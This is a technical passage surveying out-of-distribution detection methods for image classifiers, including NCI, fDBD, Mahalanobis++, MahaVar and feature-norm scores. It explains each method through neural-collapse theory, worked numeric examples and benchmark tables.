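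Other work from 2026 keeps the residual but doesn't reduce it to a single length. *MaRS* (2026) measured how much larger OOD deviations were than ID ones along each direction of the residuals of pathology images. This ratio was on average 1.64 times higher in the low-variance directions than in the high-variance ones. A plain length gives little weight to the low-variance directions, so *MaRS* divides by the ID variance along each direction.

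Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) object in *CORE* that ViM uses one global length and ignores the residual's direction. They remove only the component along the predicted class's weight vector and compare the direction of the remainder with the average direction for that class. This split differs from ViM's because the remainder still contains most of the class-mean subspace. For input A, the remainder is (0, 1, 0.5), and its second coordinate lies in the plane of the class means. Adding this comparison to the energy score raised the average AUROC over five pairings of network and ID dataset from 80.6% to 84.9%.

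*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) combines features from several layers and supplements the residual with a distance to the class means, measured inside the principal subspace. Input D has no residual but lies far from every class mean, so this kind of distance would flag it.

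## Angle and distance to the predicted class

A score can flag an input like D, whose feature lies halfway between two class means, only if it compares the feature with a particular class and not just with the subspace that all the classes span. The obvious choice is the predicted class. Some detectors compare by angle and others by distance.

### Why training features line up with the class weights

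NCI (Neural Collapse Inspired OOD detector), the method of Liu and Qin, uses the angle. It rests on a short theorem: in a collapsed network, every centred training feature converges to a multiple of the weight vector of its predicted class,

h − μ_G → λ w_c, with λ = ‖μ_c − μ_G‖ / ‖w_c‖

The proof needs only NC1 and NC3.

1. The within-class covariance Σ_W is the average of the matrices (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ, none of which can have a negative trace. If the average tends to zero, each of them must too, so every training feature h tends to its class mean μ_c.
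2. Subtract μ_G from both h and μ_c and divide by ‖μ_c − μ_G‖. The two resulting vectors still converge to each other.
3. By NC3, the second of these, (μ_c − μ_G)/‖μ_c − μ_G‖, converges to w_c/‖w_c‖.
4. By the triangle inequality, (h − μ_G)/‖μ_c − μ_G‖ converges to w_c/‖w_c‖ as well. Multiplying by ‖μ_c − μ_G‖ gives the result.

The class c is both the true and the predicted class here, because the network classifies every training example correctly in the terminal phase.

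Like neural collapse, the theorem covers only training features, so Liu and Qin tested whether the alignment helps on new inputs. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, NCI reached an AUROC of 94.4% on SVHN by epoch 50 of 100, compared with 91.3% for softmax confidence.

### Why the features need centring

The weights align with the class means after the global mean is subtracted. Adding (20, 20, 20) to every feature in the five-point example need not change the classifier's predictions, because the biases can absorb the shift. But the mean of class 2 moves to (15, 28.66, 20), and its cosine with its own weight vector falls from 1 to 0.46. The OOD input C moves to (23, 21, 28), and its cosine with the weight vector of its predicted class rises from 0.35 to 0.55, so it now ranks above a typical ID input. Subtracting the global mean restores the cosines to 1 and 0.35.

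A shift of this kind is realistic. A ResNet's encoder ends by setting negative activations to zero, so its features have no negative coordinates and their global mean lies well away from the origin. In *MahaVar*, Kim and Yoon (2026) measured the mean's length as 21.5 in an ImageNet ResNet-50, compared with about 2.0 in the transformer Swin-B and 1.7 in the transformer ViT-B.

### The NCI score

With c for the predicted class, the score is

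NCI = cos(w_c, h − μ_G) × ‖w_c‖ + α × ‖h‖₁

where ‖h‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the activations, and α is a small constant. The cosine times the weight length is what the logit would be, up to the bias, if the centred feature had length 1. The norm term then puts some of the length back in, because OOD features often lie nearer the origin.

Liu and Qin multiply the cosine by ‖w_c‖ because classes with longer weight vectors tend to have larger decision regions and less compact features, so the detector should accept a wider cone around them. They avoid using the distance from the centred feature to λw_c because it requires an estimate of λ, which is unreliable when training stops before convergence. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, without the norm term, the average AUROC over five OOD sets was 75.2% for the distance, 83.3% for the plain cosine and 84.4% for the cosine times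 the weight length, so most of the gain came from replacing the distance with an angle.

In the five-point example the weights have length 1 and the global mean is zero:

| Input | Cosine with predicted class | L1 norm | NCI, α = 0.01 | NCI, α = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (ID) | 0.992 | 10.5 | 1.10 | 2.04 |
| B | 0.941 | 1.5 | 0.96 | 1.09 |
| C | 0.349 | 12.0 | 0.47 | 1.55 |
| D | 0.500 | 10.9 | 0.61 | 1.59 |
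| E | 0.990 | 10.4 | 1.09 | 2.03 |

The cosine clearly separates both C and D from A because it is the product of the NECO ratio and the cosine between the class weight and the part of the feature inside the plane. The NECO ratio is 0.368 for C and 1.000 for D, and the in-plane cosine is 0.949 for C and 0.5 for D.

B points 20 degrees away from its class, compared with 7 degrees for A, but a threshold for a network with loose clusters would still accept B. The norm term widens the gap between A and B from 0.05 to 0.14 at α = 0.01, and to 0.95 at α = 0.1. The larger α also raises C and D above B because their features are long, but E remains indistinguishable from A.

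D has the lowest cosine possible for a feature in the plane of three classes. With C classes the minimum is 1/(C−1), so the angle can separate ID from OOD inputs more widely as the number of classes grows. This helps little with an input halfway between two classes, whose cosine rises from 0.5 for three classes to about 0.71 for a thousand.

### CTM and fDBD

Other detectors measure nearly the same thing. CTM (Class Typical Matching), from *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), scores an input by the plain cosine between its feature and a typical ID feature. It uses neither the weight length nor a norm term. The paper contrasts CTM with detectors that use Euclidean distance, among them the nearest-neighbour detector. That contrast is smaller than it sounds, since the nearest-neighbour detector first scales features to length 1, and for two vectors of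 length 1

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

so the nearest neighbour is simply the training feature with the highest cosine.

fDBD (fast Decision Boundary based Detector), which Liu and Qin introduced in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (2023), starts from the boundaries between classes. For the predicted class m and any other class k, the boundary is the set of features for which the two logits tie. The distance from h to it is |z_m − z_k| / ‖w_m − w_k‖. The score averages this distance over all the other classes and divides by how far the feature lies from the training mean:

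fDBD = (1/(C−1)) × Σ_{k≠m} |z_m − z_k| / (‖w_m − w_k‖ × ‖h − μ_G‖)

fDBD is based on the idea that ID features tend to lie farther from the decision boundaries than OOD features, so changing their prediction takes a larger shift. Liu and Qin divide a feature's average distance to the boundaries by its distance from the training mean, because the average distance grows for both ID and OOD features as they move away from that mean. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe the division as comparing ID and OOD inputs at equal levels of deviation. fDBD has no constants to tune.

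In a fully collapsed network, this score reduces to the cosine. The weights then have equal lengths and sum to zero, so the differences w_m − w_k over all k ≠ m add up to C × w_m, and every ‖w_m − w_k‖ is the same. If the biases offset the global mean, the formula becomes

fDBD = √(C / (2(C−1))) × cos(w_m, h − μ_G)

Input D can be used as a check. It lies on the boundary between classes 1 and 2 (distance 0) and is 6.93 from the boundary with class 3. The average of these distances is 3.46. Dividing that by D's length of 8 gives 0.433, which is √(3/4) times D's cosine, 0.5.

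Under exact collapse, fDBD and the angle part of NCI therefore rank inputs identically. If the global mean is also zero and the typical feature is the class mean, CTM and the nearest-neighbour distance give the same ranking, because all the training features of a class sit at one point. On a real network, any difference between these scores comes from centring, unequal weight lengths or the network's departures from the simplex.

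### What "best overall" means for NCI

Liu and Qin tested NCI on two standard benchmarks, CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and ImageNet with a ResNet-50. They set α to 0.01 for CIFAR-10 and 0.001 for ImageNet by tuning on images of Gaussian noise as a stand-in for OOD data, which is more realistic than tuning on the test sets, as NECO does. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over six OOD sets for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. SCALE and ASH both multiply the activations by a factor computed from the largest ones and then apply the energy score. ASH also sets the small activations to zero.

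| Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Mean of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 89.83 | 81.55 | 85.69 |
| Nearest neighbours | 92.18 | 82.55 | 87.38 |
| ViM | 91.88 | 84.44 | 88.16 |
| NECO | 90.03 | 85.93 | 87.98 |
| fDBD | 89.36 | 86.05 | 87.71 |
| ASH | 77.41 | 88.71 | 83.06 |
| SCALE | 86.01 | 90.28 | 88.15 |
| NCI without the norm term | 90.47 | 84.41 | 87.44 |
| NCI | 90.46 | 88.56 | 89.51 |

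NCI is "best overall" by the mean in the last column, which is about 1.3 points above those of its closest rivals, although it is third on each benchmark. This is fair as a claim about consistency, because the nearest-neighbour detector leads on CIFAR-10 but loses to NCI by 6 points on ImageNet, while SCALE leads on ImageNet but loses to NCI on CIFAR-10. But a user whose network is much like one of the two tested would do better with the leader on that benchmark. The mean also gives equal weight to two benchmarks on which the gains differ a lot. On CIFAR-10, NCI beats softmax confidence by only 0.6 points.

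The norm term adds 4.2 points on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-10. Liu and Qin attribute the difference to the looser ID clusters of the ResNet-50, which weaken any score that depends on clustering. Adding the same term to the nearest-neighbour distance raised its ImageNet average from 82.4% to 86.4%. The L1 norm alone reached 78.9%. The value of α matters little within its order of magnitude, as the average stayed between 88.2% and 88.6% for values from 0.0006 to 0.0014.

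NCI also takes little compute, because it needs only the global mean and the classifier's existing weights. Scoring an ImageNet image took 6.84 milliseconds, including the network's computation, compared with 6.85 for softmax confidence, 9.55 for ViM and NECO, and 10.31 for nearest neighbours.

Kim and Yoon reran the method with their own code and got similar results, with 90.4% on CIFAR-10 and, on ImageNet, 84.5% without the norm filter and 88.2% with it. The best α they found on the CIFAR data was zero, which reduces the score to the angle.

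### Distance to the training features

The nearest-neighbour detector, which dates from 2022, scales all features to length 1 and scores an input by the distance to its k-th nearest training feature. It makes no assumption about the shape of the clusters, but it has to store training features and search them for every input. Kim and Yoon kept only a random 1% of the training set.

The Mahalanobis score, from 2018, summarises each class by its mean and all classes by one shared within-class covariance Σ:

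d_c(h) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The score is −min_c d_c(h), the negative of the smallest distance to any class. When Σ is diagonal, d_c is the sum of the squared deviations from the class mean, each divided by the variance in that coordinate, so a deviation counts for more in directions where ID features hardly vary. The distance includes deviations both inside and outside the class-mean subspace.

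The method models the classes as Gaussians with the same covariance. If this model is right, the squared distance of an ID input from its own class mean follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are dimensions. In the three-dimensional example, 95% of ID inputs have a squared distance below 7.81, so this is the natural cut-off.

The outcome depends heavily on the covariance. Here are the squared distances to class 1, the nearest class for all five inputs (tied with class 2 for D), under a tight and a loose covariance:

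| Input | Σ = diag(1, 1, 0.25) | Σ = diag(25, 25, 0.25) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (ID) | 3.00 | 1.08 |
| B | 81.4 | 3.60 |
| C | 306 | 258 |
| D | 84.0 | 3.36 |
| E | 3.52 | 0.76 |

For B the difference from the class mean is (−9, 0.2, 0.3). The squared distance is 81/1 + 0.04/1 + 0.09/0.25 = 81.4 with the tight covariance and 81/25 + 0.04/25 + 0.09/0.25 = 3.60 with the loose one. For D the difference is (−6, 6.93, 0), and the squared distances are 84.0 and 3.36. A detector using the tight covariance flags both points, but one using the loose covariance accepts them, along with the origin, whose squared distance is 100/25 = 4. Only C is far from the mean under both covariances, because both are narrow in the third coordinate.

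The shared covariance can be this large even when no class varies widely in every direction. Suppose the features of each class vary mostly in length, with a standard deviation of 7 along the class mean and only 1 perpendicular to it in the plane. The three class means point 120 degrees apart, so averaging the class covariances gives a variance of (49 + 1)/2 = 25 in every direction. The detector therefore tolerates sideways deviations much larger than those of any class, which is why it accepts D.

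Short features are more likely to be accepted as ID when the feature space has more dimensions. Averaged over the training set, the squared distance to the correct class mean always equals the number of dimensions D, because the average is the trace of Σ⁻¹Σ. In a network with 1,024-dimensional features, a typical ID input has a squared distance of about 1,024, summed over many small deviations. The origin deviates from a class mean in only one direction, so it will look more typical than most ID inputs unless it lies more than about 32 standard deviations from that mean.

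### Mahalanobis++ and features of varying length

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that real networks behave this way. They wanted to explain why the Mahalanobis score works very well on some ImageNet networks and poorly on others of similar accuracy. With NINCO as the OOD set, the score's FPR95 was 31.3% on a ViT-B/16 with 84.5% classification accuracy but 58.2% on a SwinV2-B transformer with 87.1%.

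The cause was the length of the features, which varied widely in the SwinV2-B, both within and between classes, with heavy tails. Under the Gaussian model, high-dimensional features would have nearly the same length within each class, because ‖h‖² concentrates around the trace of Σ plus ‖μ_c‖². The class covariances also differed from the shared covariance. Samples with short features got small Mahalanobis distances whether they were ID or OOD.

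Müller and Hein then multiplied the OOD features of the SwinV2-B by a constant and left the ID features unchanged. Doubling the length of the OOD features reduced the false positives to zero. Halving it made the detector accept every OOD input, as did every smaller factor, including zero, which puts all OOD features at the origin. The detector therefore treats the whole neighbourhood of the origin as ID. The same flaw probably explains why the score fails on many plain or noisy synthetic images, which should be easy to detect but tend to produce weak activations and short features. The score had an FPR95 of at least 10% on 10 of 17 kinds of such images for the SwinV2, and on 14 for a ViT pretrained with CLIP.

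To fix this, they divide every feature by its length before estimating the class means and covariance, and do the same with each new input. Suppose the normalised features in the example have the tight covariance rescaled to unit length, diag(0.01, 0.01, 0.0025). The squared distances are 2.4 for A, 36 for B and 100 for D, so the detector flags both B and D.

B stands out only because its direction differs from those of the class means, mainly in the third coordinate. An OOD feature of (1, 0, 0) would normalise to the mean direction of class 1 and get a distance of zero. Normalisation therefore helps detect short features only when they point away from the classes.

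In practice the first kind seems to be more common. Müller and Hein compared the two versions on 44 ImageNet networks with five OOD sets. Normalisation lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% and improved it on 41 of the 44 networks. ViM averaged 41.9%, fDBD 47.8% and nearest neighbours 48.9%. Normalisation also cut the number of failed synthetic-image tests to zero on each of the three networks for which they highlight this result.

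Two of the three exceptions are vision transformers trained with "augreg", a recipe of data augmentation and regularisation. Their feature lengths already varied little, so there was nothing to correct. The third is a ResNet-50, whose FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%.

Müller and Hein also tested a variant, the relative Mahalanobis score, which subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. It averaged 41.8% without normalisation and 38.9% with it.

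The covariance may contribute little to the Mahalanobis method. When Kim and Yoon replaced the Mahalanobis distance with the Euclidean distance to the class means of normalised features, the average AUROC over three ImageNet networks fell only from 87.7% to 87.4%. This suggests that most of the method's strength comes from comparing feature directions with class means, which is close to what CTM does.

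### MahaVar and the spread of distances across classes

The Mahalanobis score uses only the distance to the nearest class. Kim and Yoon sorted the distances to all classes and found a pattern in the rest. For ID inputs the smallest distance is much smaller than the others, which then level off almost immediately. For OOD inputs the drop at the nearest class is less pronounced. A sharp minimum makes the distances vary more across classes, so they add the variance to the Mahalanobis++ score:

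MahaVar = −min_c d_c(ĥ) + α × Var_c[d_c(ĥ)], where ĥ = h/‖h‖

They justify this with neural collapse. Take ordinary squared distance, centre the features before normalising them, and suppose that the class means form an exact simplex with vectors of length R. Then

‖ĥ − μ_c‖² = 1 + R² − 2 ĥ·μ_c

and only the last term varies with the class. Its variance works out to

Var_c = 4R²ρ / (C−1)

where ρ is the squared length of the projection of ĥ onto the class-mean subspace. This is exactly the square of the NECO ratio. Under full collapse, then, the variance contains no new kind of information: MahaVar combines the angle to the nearest class with the share of the feature inside the subspace.

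The formula also explains why the variance is a poor score by itself. With R = 1, the variance is 1.99 for A, 1.84 for B, 0.27 for C and 2.00 for both D and E. D gets the highest possible value because its one very large distance, to class 3, produces the same variance as the one very small distance of an ID input. On ImageNet, the variance alone averaged an AUROC of only 59.9%.

Kim and Yoon prove that ID inputs have a higher variance than an OOD input if the OOD input is nearly perpendicular to every class mean. Under exact collapse with 1,000 classes, its absolute cosine with every class mean must stay below 1/√999, or about 0.03. This condition is very strict, since a random direction in the 2,048 dimensions of a ResNet-50 would typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.07 with at least one class mean. Kim and Yoon also show that whenever the condition holds, the nearest-class distance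 already ranks the ID and OOD inputs correctly.

The more useful evidence is that the average ρ was higher for ID than for OOD inputs in all 22 combinations of network and dataset with at least as many feature dimensions as classes. The variance can then correct some errors of the nearest-class distance if α is large enough.

They ran all the scores under one protocol, with these average AUROC values in percent (ResNet-18 for the CIFAR sets, ResNet-50 for ImageNet):

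| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 89.9 | 78.7 | 81.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 91.8 | 78.4 | 80.5 |
| fDBD | 88.6 | 80.8 | 86.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 88.1 | 66.9 | 66.5 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 90.8 | 82.8 | 87.1 |
| MahaVar | 91.1 | 83.8 | 88.2 |
| SCALE | 86.6 | 81.4 | 90.4 |

Normalisation makes by far the largest difference, about 16 points on CIFAR-100 and 21 on ImageNet. The variance term adds about a point on both. Nearest neighbours still lead on CIFAR-10, and SCALE still leads on the ImageNet ResNet-50, in line with Liu and Qin's results.

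Adding the variance also does not always help. On CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the OOD set, it lowered the AUROC from 90.2% to 85.2%. The benefit seems to depend on using the full set of distances. When Kim and Yoon replaced the variance with the gap between the two nearest classes, or with the sum of all the other distances, tuning gave the replacement a weight of zero.

A weakness of the main version is that Kim and Yoon tuned α on a sample of OOD images, which they acknowledge is rarely available in deployment. For the ImageNet experiments, the sample came from OpenImage-O, which is also the source of one of the five test sets. A version without α, which divides the variance by the smallest distance, did about as well on the ResNet-50 (88.4% against 88.2%), but they tested it only on that network.

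Another difference between theory and practice is that the proofs subtract the global mean before normalising and the detector does not. The detector skips this step because centring reduced the AUROC of Mahalanobis++ from 87.1% to 78.7% and that of MahaVar from 88.2% to 85.3% on the ResNet-50, though it made almost no difference on the two transformers. NCI still needs centring because it compares features with the weights, which line up only with centred means. The Mahalanobis score compares features with class means that contain the same global mean, so the global mean cancels in the difference h − μ_c, and centring has an effect only through the normalisation step. Kim and Yoon suspect that the drop on the ResNet-50 comes from its non-negative activations and long global mean, but leave the exact cause open.

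Published figures for the plain Mahalanobis score can also depend heavily on the implementation. Kim and Yoon got 88.1% with it on CIFAR-10, while Liu and Qin list 69.4%, taken from the OpenOOD benchmark. The gap may arise because the original method adds noise to the inputs and combines several layers, whereas Kim and Yoon used only the last-layer features.

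## Feature length, and why OOD inputs often sit near the origin

The plain Mahalanobis score accepts almost any feature near the origin, and an angle contains no information about how far out a feature lies. The simplest score that covers this gap is the feature norm,

S(x) = ‖h‖ = √(h_1² + … + h_D²)

where a short feature is a sign of an unfamiliar input. Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, date its first use for OOD detection to 2018.

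In the five-point example, the norms are 9.07 for A, 1.06 for B, 8.60 for C, 8.00 for D and 8.89 for E. Only B clearly stands out, because the lengths of ID features also vary and a threshold loose enough to accept them would also accept C, D and E. The norm is a useful addition to the residual and the angle because B is undetected by the residual and barely detected by the angle. It adds less to the max logit, which already depends on the length.

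Some detectors, including NCI, use the L1 norm. For a given length, it is largest when the activation is spread evenly over the coordinates, so it ranks C and D above A. It still worked best when Liu and Qin compared norms for the second term of NCI on an ImageNet ResNet-50. With iNaturalist as the OOD set, the AUROC was 97.0% with the L1 norm, 94.0% with the L2 norm and 92.7% with the largest single activation. The last of these was no better than using the angle alone.

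All these norms measure length from the origin, which may not be a meaningful point. Adding (20, 20, 20) to every feature in the example, as in the earlier test of centring, gives B a norm of 35.5 and the mean of class 3 a norm of 27.5. B then looks more familiar than a typical member of class 3. Measuring from (20, 20, 20) instead restores the original ranking.

### Explanations for short OOD features

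*Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses the place where features start before training as its reference point. A randomly initialised network usually maps all inputs, ID and OOD, to nearly the same point F*. Training then moves the ID features away, while the OOD features mostly stay near F*. The score is the distance ‖F(x) − F*‖, where F(x) is the feature of x and F* is estimated as the average feature of random-noise images. If F* is the origin, the score is the feature norm.

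Their explanation comes from the equation for how a feature moves under gradient descent:

dF(x)/dt = −Σ_m Θ(x, x_m) ∂L/∂F(x_m), with Θ(x, x_m) = (∂F(x)/∂θ)(∂F(x_m)/∂θ)ᵀ

The sum runs over the training images x_m, L is the loss and θ is the encoder's weights. Θ(x, x_m) measures how much a weight change that moves the feature of x_m also moves the feature of x. The factor ∂L/∂F(x_m) is the same for every x. If Θ(x, x_m) is small for every training image, the feature of x therefore hardly moves. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the features of digits moved faster during training than those of clothing images.

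This explains why OOD features stay near F*, but F* is near the origin only in some networks. Huang and colleagues also limit their claim to OOD samples "with bounded norms". Some such limit is necessary because the features of a network with ReLU activations (which set negative values to zero) usually grow without bound as the input is scaled up.

Their detector reached an AUROC of 93.1% with the dog classes of ImageNet as ID data and other ImageNet images as OOD data, compared with 88.5% for softmax confidence. But it combined distances from all layers, with weights fitted on a validation sample that included OOD images, so we can't infer from this result how well the last layer would do alone.

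According to the familiarity hypothesis, many units respond to a pattern that helped separate the training classes, such as fur or a wheel. An input without these patterns activates the units weakly, so its feature is short. *T2FNorm* (Regmi, Panthi et al., 2023) gives the same account for convolutional networks, whose last-layer feature is an average of non-negative activations over the image.

If this is right, a short feature indicates that the input lacks familiar patterns, not that it contains new ones. A dog half hidden behind a fence could then look OOD, and a photograph of a dog next to an unknown machine could look ID. A new class that shares most of its patterns with a known one would also have a long feature. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the name "familiarity trap" for the tendency to confuse such classes with known ones at high confidence.

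Park and colleagues argue that the L1 norm of a feature vector is the confidence of a classifier hidden in the network. Their argument for the last layer has three steps.

1. Replace every classifier weight by its sign, +1 or −1. The hidden logit of class k is then the sum of the activations with positive weights minus the sum of those with negative weights.
2. Suppose that training has matched the signs to the activations, so that every active unit has a positive weight for the correct class.
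3. The hidden logit of that class then adds up all the activations, which is the L1 norm. No class can have a larger hidden logit, so the norm is the maximum.

For the feature (2, 0, 1, 0), a class with signs (+, −, +, −) has a hidden logit of 2 + 1 = 3, which equals the L1 norm, while a class with signs (+, +, −, −) has a hidden logit of 2 − 1 = 1. When some active units have negative weights, the norm exceeds the hidden logit by twice the total activation of those units. Park and colleagues found that this gap shrank during training in a five-layer network on CIFAR-10.

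The theorem alone does not show that OOD inputs have shorter features. Park and colleagues also need to assume that hidden confidence is low on OOD inputs. That assumption is close to what needed explaining, and ordinary confidence is often high on such inputs.

In one experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with four kinds of labels: the true classes, random binary labels, a separate label for every image, and one label for all images. The feature norm separated OOD inputs from the training images in every case except the last. With random labels, however, it did not separate OOD inputs from new ID images. Training a network to tell images apart is therefore enough to produce long features, even if the classes are meaningless, but detection on new images also requires labels that group related images.

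Liu and Qin use neural collapse to explain why OOD features often sit near the origin. They argue that training features need enough length to spread out into a simplex, while nothing pushes OOD features to expand. The weak point in this argument is that NC2 doesn't set the size of the simplex. It fixes the angles and makes the lengths equal, but a simplex with a radius of 0.001 satisfies it as well as one with a radius of 10.

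Features are instead pushed to grow longer by cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which is −log of the softmax probability of the correct class. Confidence grows with feature length, so lengthening a correctly classified feature lowers this loss. However, longer weight vectors lower it just as well. Park and colleagues also found that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, shortened features overall but left an obvious gap in length between ID and OOD inputs. An explanation therefore has to account for this gap, and Huang and colleagues' equation seems to come closest because it covers how training on one input affects another.

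### The objection that collapse makes all lengths equal

Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2024), in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, draw the opposite conclusion from neural collapse. When features and weights are bounded, cross-entropy reaches its minimum only if the features within each class coincide and all features have the same length. As a network approaches this state, the features of a clear photograph of a dog and a poor one become closer in length, so the norm loses information about the individual image.

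They checked this in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs. The norms of ID images varied less as training went on. At the end, the average norm was almost the same for CIFAR-10 test images, images of house numbers, CIFAR-10 images with scrambled pixels and pure Gaussian noise. This also counts against the familiarity hypothesis, at least for the last layer of this network, because noise should contain few of the learned patterns. Regmi and colleagues found similarly close averages in their own ResNet-18, 6.16 for ID and 5.43 for OOD inputs.

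But the norm can still detect OOD inputs when all ID features have the same length. If every ID feature had a length of exactly 10, a detector could flag anything with a length of 9. The norm fails only if OOD features have that length too, and neural collapse does not imply this because it describes training data. Haas and colleagues hypothesise that the network equalises ID lengths by learning to produce similar lengths for any input, and their measurements support this for one network. NC2 also equalises lengths measured from the global mean, so raw norms can still differ between classes when that mean is far from the origin.

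Other networks vary widely. In Liu and Qin's tests on an ImageNet ResNet-50, the L1 norm alone had these AUROC values in percent, compared with the energy score:

| OOD set | L1 norm | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SSB-hard (near) | 68.8 | 72.1 |
| NINCO (near) | 68.3 | 79.7 |
| iNaturalist (far) | 90.9 | 90.6 |
| Textures (far) | 88.2 | 88.7 |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 78.5 | 89.1 |
| Average | 78.9 | 84.0 |

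The norm matches the energy score on two far-OOD sets but falls well behind on NINCO and OpenImage-O. It is still useful, but its average is also below softmax confidence's 81.6%.

Park and colleagues got only 58.0% with the L1 norm on another ImageNet ResNet-50, which was trained with a different loss and tested on different OOD sets. Dividing the L1 norm by the number of active units raised this to 92.3%. They call this quotient the negative-aware norm, and it equals the average activation of the active units. For example, (2, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 0) both have an L1 norm of 3, but their negative-aware norms are 1.5 and 1.

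They added the divisor because ID inputs switch more units off. This can be reconciled with the familiarity hypothesis, in which OOD inputs activate fewer units, if ID inputs activate a few units strongly and OOD inputs activate many weakly.

The norm score ranks unusually long features as the most familiar, but a density model fitted to ID features can rank them as outliers. Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, found that such a model assigned low likelihood to some very long ID features, so even a perfect picture of a cat could be classified as OOD. They interpret length as the network's overall confidence and direction as agreement with the classes. Dividing each feature by its length before fitting the model substantially improved the detection of far-OOD inputs.

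### Choosing an earlier layer

If training equalises feature lengths in the last layer, lengths in an earlier layer may be more useful. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022) found in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* that OOD images strongly activated the last block (group of layers) of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, but only weakly activated the block before it. Their method chooses a block without any OOD data.

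1. Cut each training image into a 3×3 grid and shuffle the pieces. The result has the textures of the original but no recognisable object.
2. For each block, compute the norm of every channel of activations, counting only positive values, and average over the channels.
3. Divide the average for the original image by that for the shuffled one, and choose the block where this ratio is largest on average.

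In the ResNet-18 the method chose the second-to-last block. These are the resulting FPR95 values in percent, compared with the energy score:

| OOD set | Norm of chosen block | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 7.1 | 30.5 |
| Textures | 31.2 | 45.8 |
| Places365 | 62.5 | 43.7 |
| Average of six sets | 25.7 | 29.7 |

The norm detects house numbers and textures well but Places365 poorly. Yu and colleagues attribute this to visual complexity. House numbers contain few edges and activate even the early blocks weakly, while Places365 scenes are about as complex as CIFAR-10 images and differ mainly in content. An early-layer norm thus detects far-OOD images partly by their simplicity. This helps little with near-OOD images and can cause plain ID images to be flagged as OOD. Yu and colleagues report that low-quality ID images get low norms.

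The norm of the chosen block also improved other detectors. When Yu and colleagues used it instead of the last block's norm in the energy score, the average FPR95 fell from 29.7% to 17.6%. The length of the last-layer feature was evidently making the energy score worse in this network.

The order of operations inside a block also matters. When the ResNet-18 was rebuilt with batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from the training data, before the convolution, the norm's FPR95 on Places365 fell from 62.5% to 49.3%. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 with the usual order, the method did worse than ReAct, with an average FPR95 of 35.5% against 31.4%, but it did much better than ReAct on VGG16, an older network.

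All these results come from dated convolutional networks. In 2025, Müller and Hein reported that the basic assumption of norm-based detectors, such as the negative-aware norm, fails for some newer networks, so these detectors may need special training schemes.

### Training without the length

Haas and colleagues propose such a scheme, which takes two extra lines of code. During training, the network divides each feature by its length before the final linear layer:

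ĥ = h / ‖h‖

The loss is computed from ĥ = h/‖h‖, which always has length 1, so the equal-length condition holds automatically. The length of h itself can therefore differ between images. At test time, the score is ‖h‖, the length before normalisation.

The lengths not only become free but also tend to grow. To see why, write the loss of one image as a function L(h) of its feature. Stretching the feature does not change ĥ, so L(t·h) = L(h) for every t > 0. The derivative with respect to t must therefore be zero, and at t = 1 it equals

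h · ∇L(h) = 0

The gradient is perpendicular to the feature. A gradient step Δ = −η∇L(h), where η is the step size, is then perpendicular too, and by Pythagoras

‖h + Δ‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖Δ‖²

A step perpendicular to a feature always makes the feature longer. For example, the feature (3, 4) has length 5, and the step (−0.8, 0.6) is perpendicular to it and has length 1. Adding the step gives (2.2, 4.6), whose squared length is 4.84 + 21.16 = 26 = 25 + 1.

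The growth slows because the gradient is inversely proportional to ‖h‖. When a feature is twice as long, each step is half as long, and a step of a given size changes the feature's direction half as much. If nothing else changes, ‖h‖⁴ grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so doubling the length takes about sixteen times as many steps.

This derivation assumes that gradient descent adjusts the feature directly, but the updates change the encoder's weights, which in turn moves the feature. In Huang and colleagues' equation, the change in one feature combines the gradients of all the training images, each multiplied by a matrix Θ. This change need not be perpendicular to the feature and can even shorten it. Weight decay also counteracts feature growth. Haas and colleagues acknowledge the effect of weight decay but otherwise apply the perpendicular step directly to weight updates,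 which is too strong a claim.

They tested whether features that change more become longer. After training, they grouped the CIFAR-10 training images by feature length and added up how far each group's features had moved from epoch to epoch. The longest features had moved most, but a network trained without normalisation showed no such relation. The relation is partly automatic, because a feature that starts near the origin must move far to become long.

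The reason this should favour ID inputs at test time is less certain. Haas and colleagues suggest that patterns common to many training images receive more weight updates, and that feature length therefore measures how familiar an image's patterns are. They leave the exact cause to future work.

The measured effect is large. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, of the feature norm for standard networks and for networks trained with normalised features. The compact transformer is a small network that combines convolutions with attention.

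| Network | Training data | SVHN, standard | SVHN, normalised | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, normalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 77.8 | 97.4 | 81.0 | 88.7 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 85.8 | 98.6 | 77.7 | 90.4 |
| Compact transformer | CIFAR-10 | 62.2 | 92.0 | 70.9 | 89.7 |
| ResNet-18 | Traffic signs | 50.5 | 95.6 | 45.7 | 93.6 |
| ResNet-18 | TinyImageNet | 65.7 | 85.4 | 63.5 | 62.0 |

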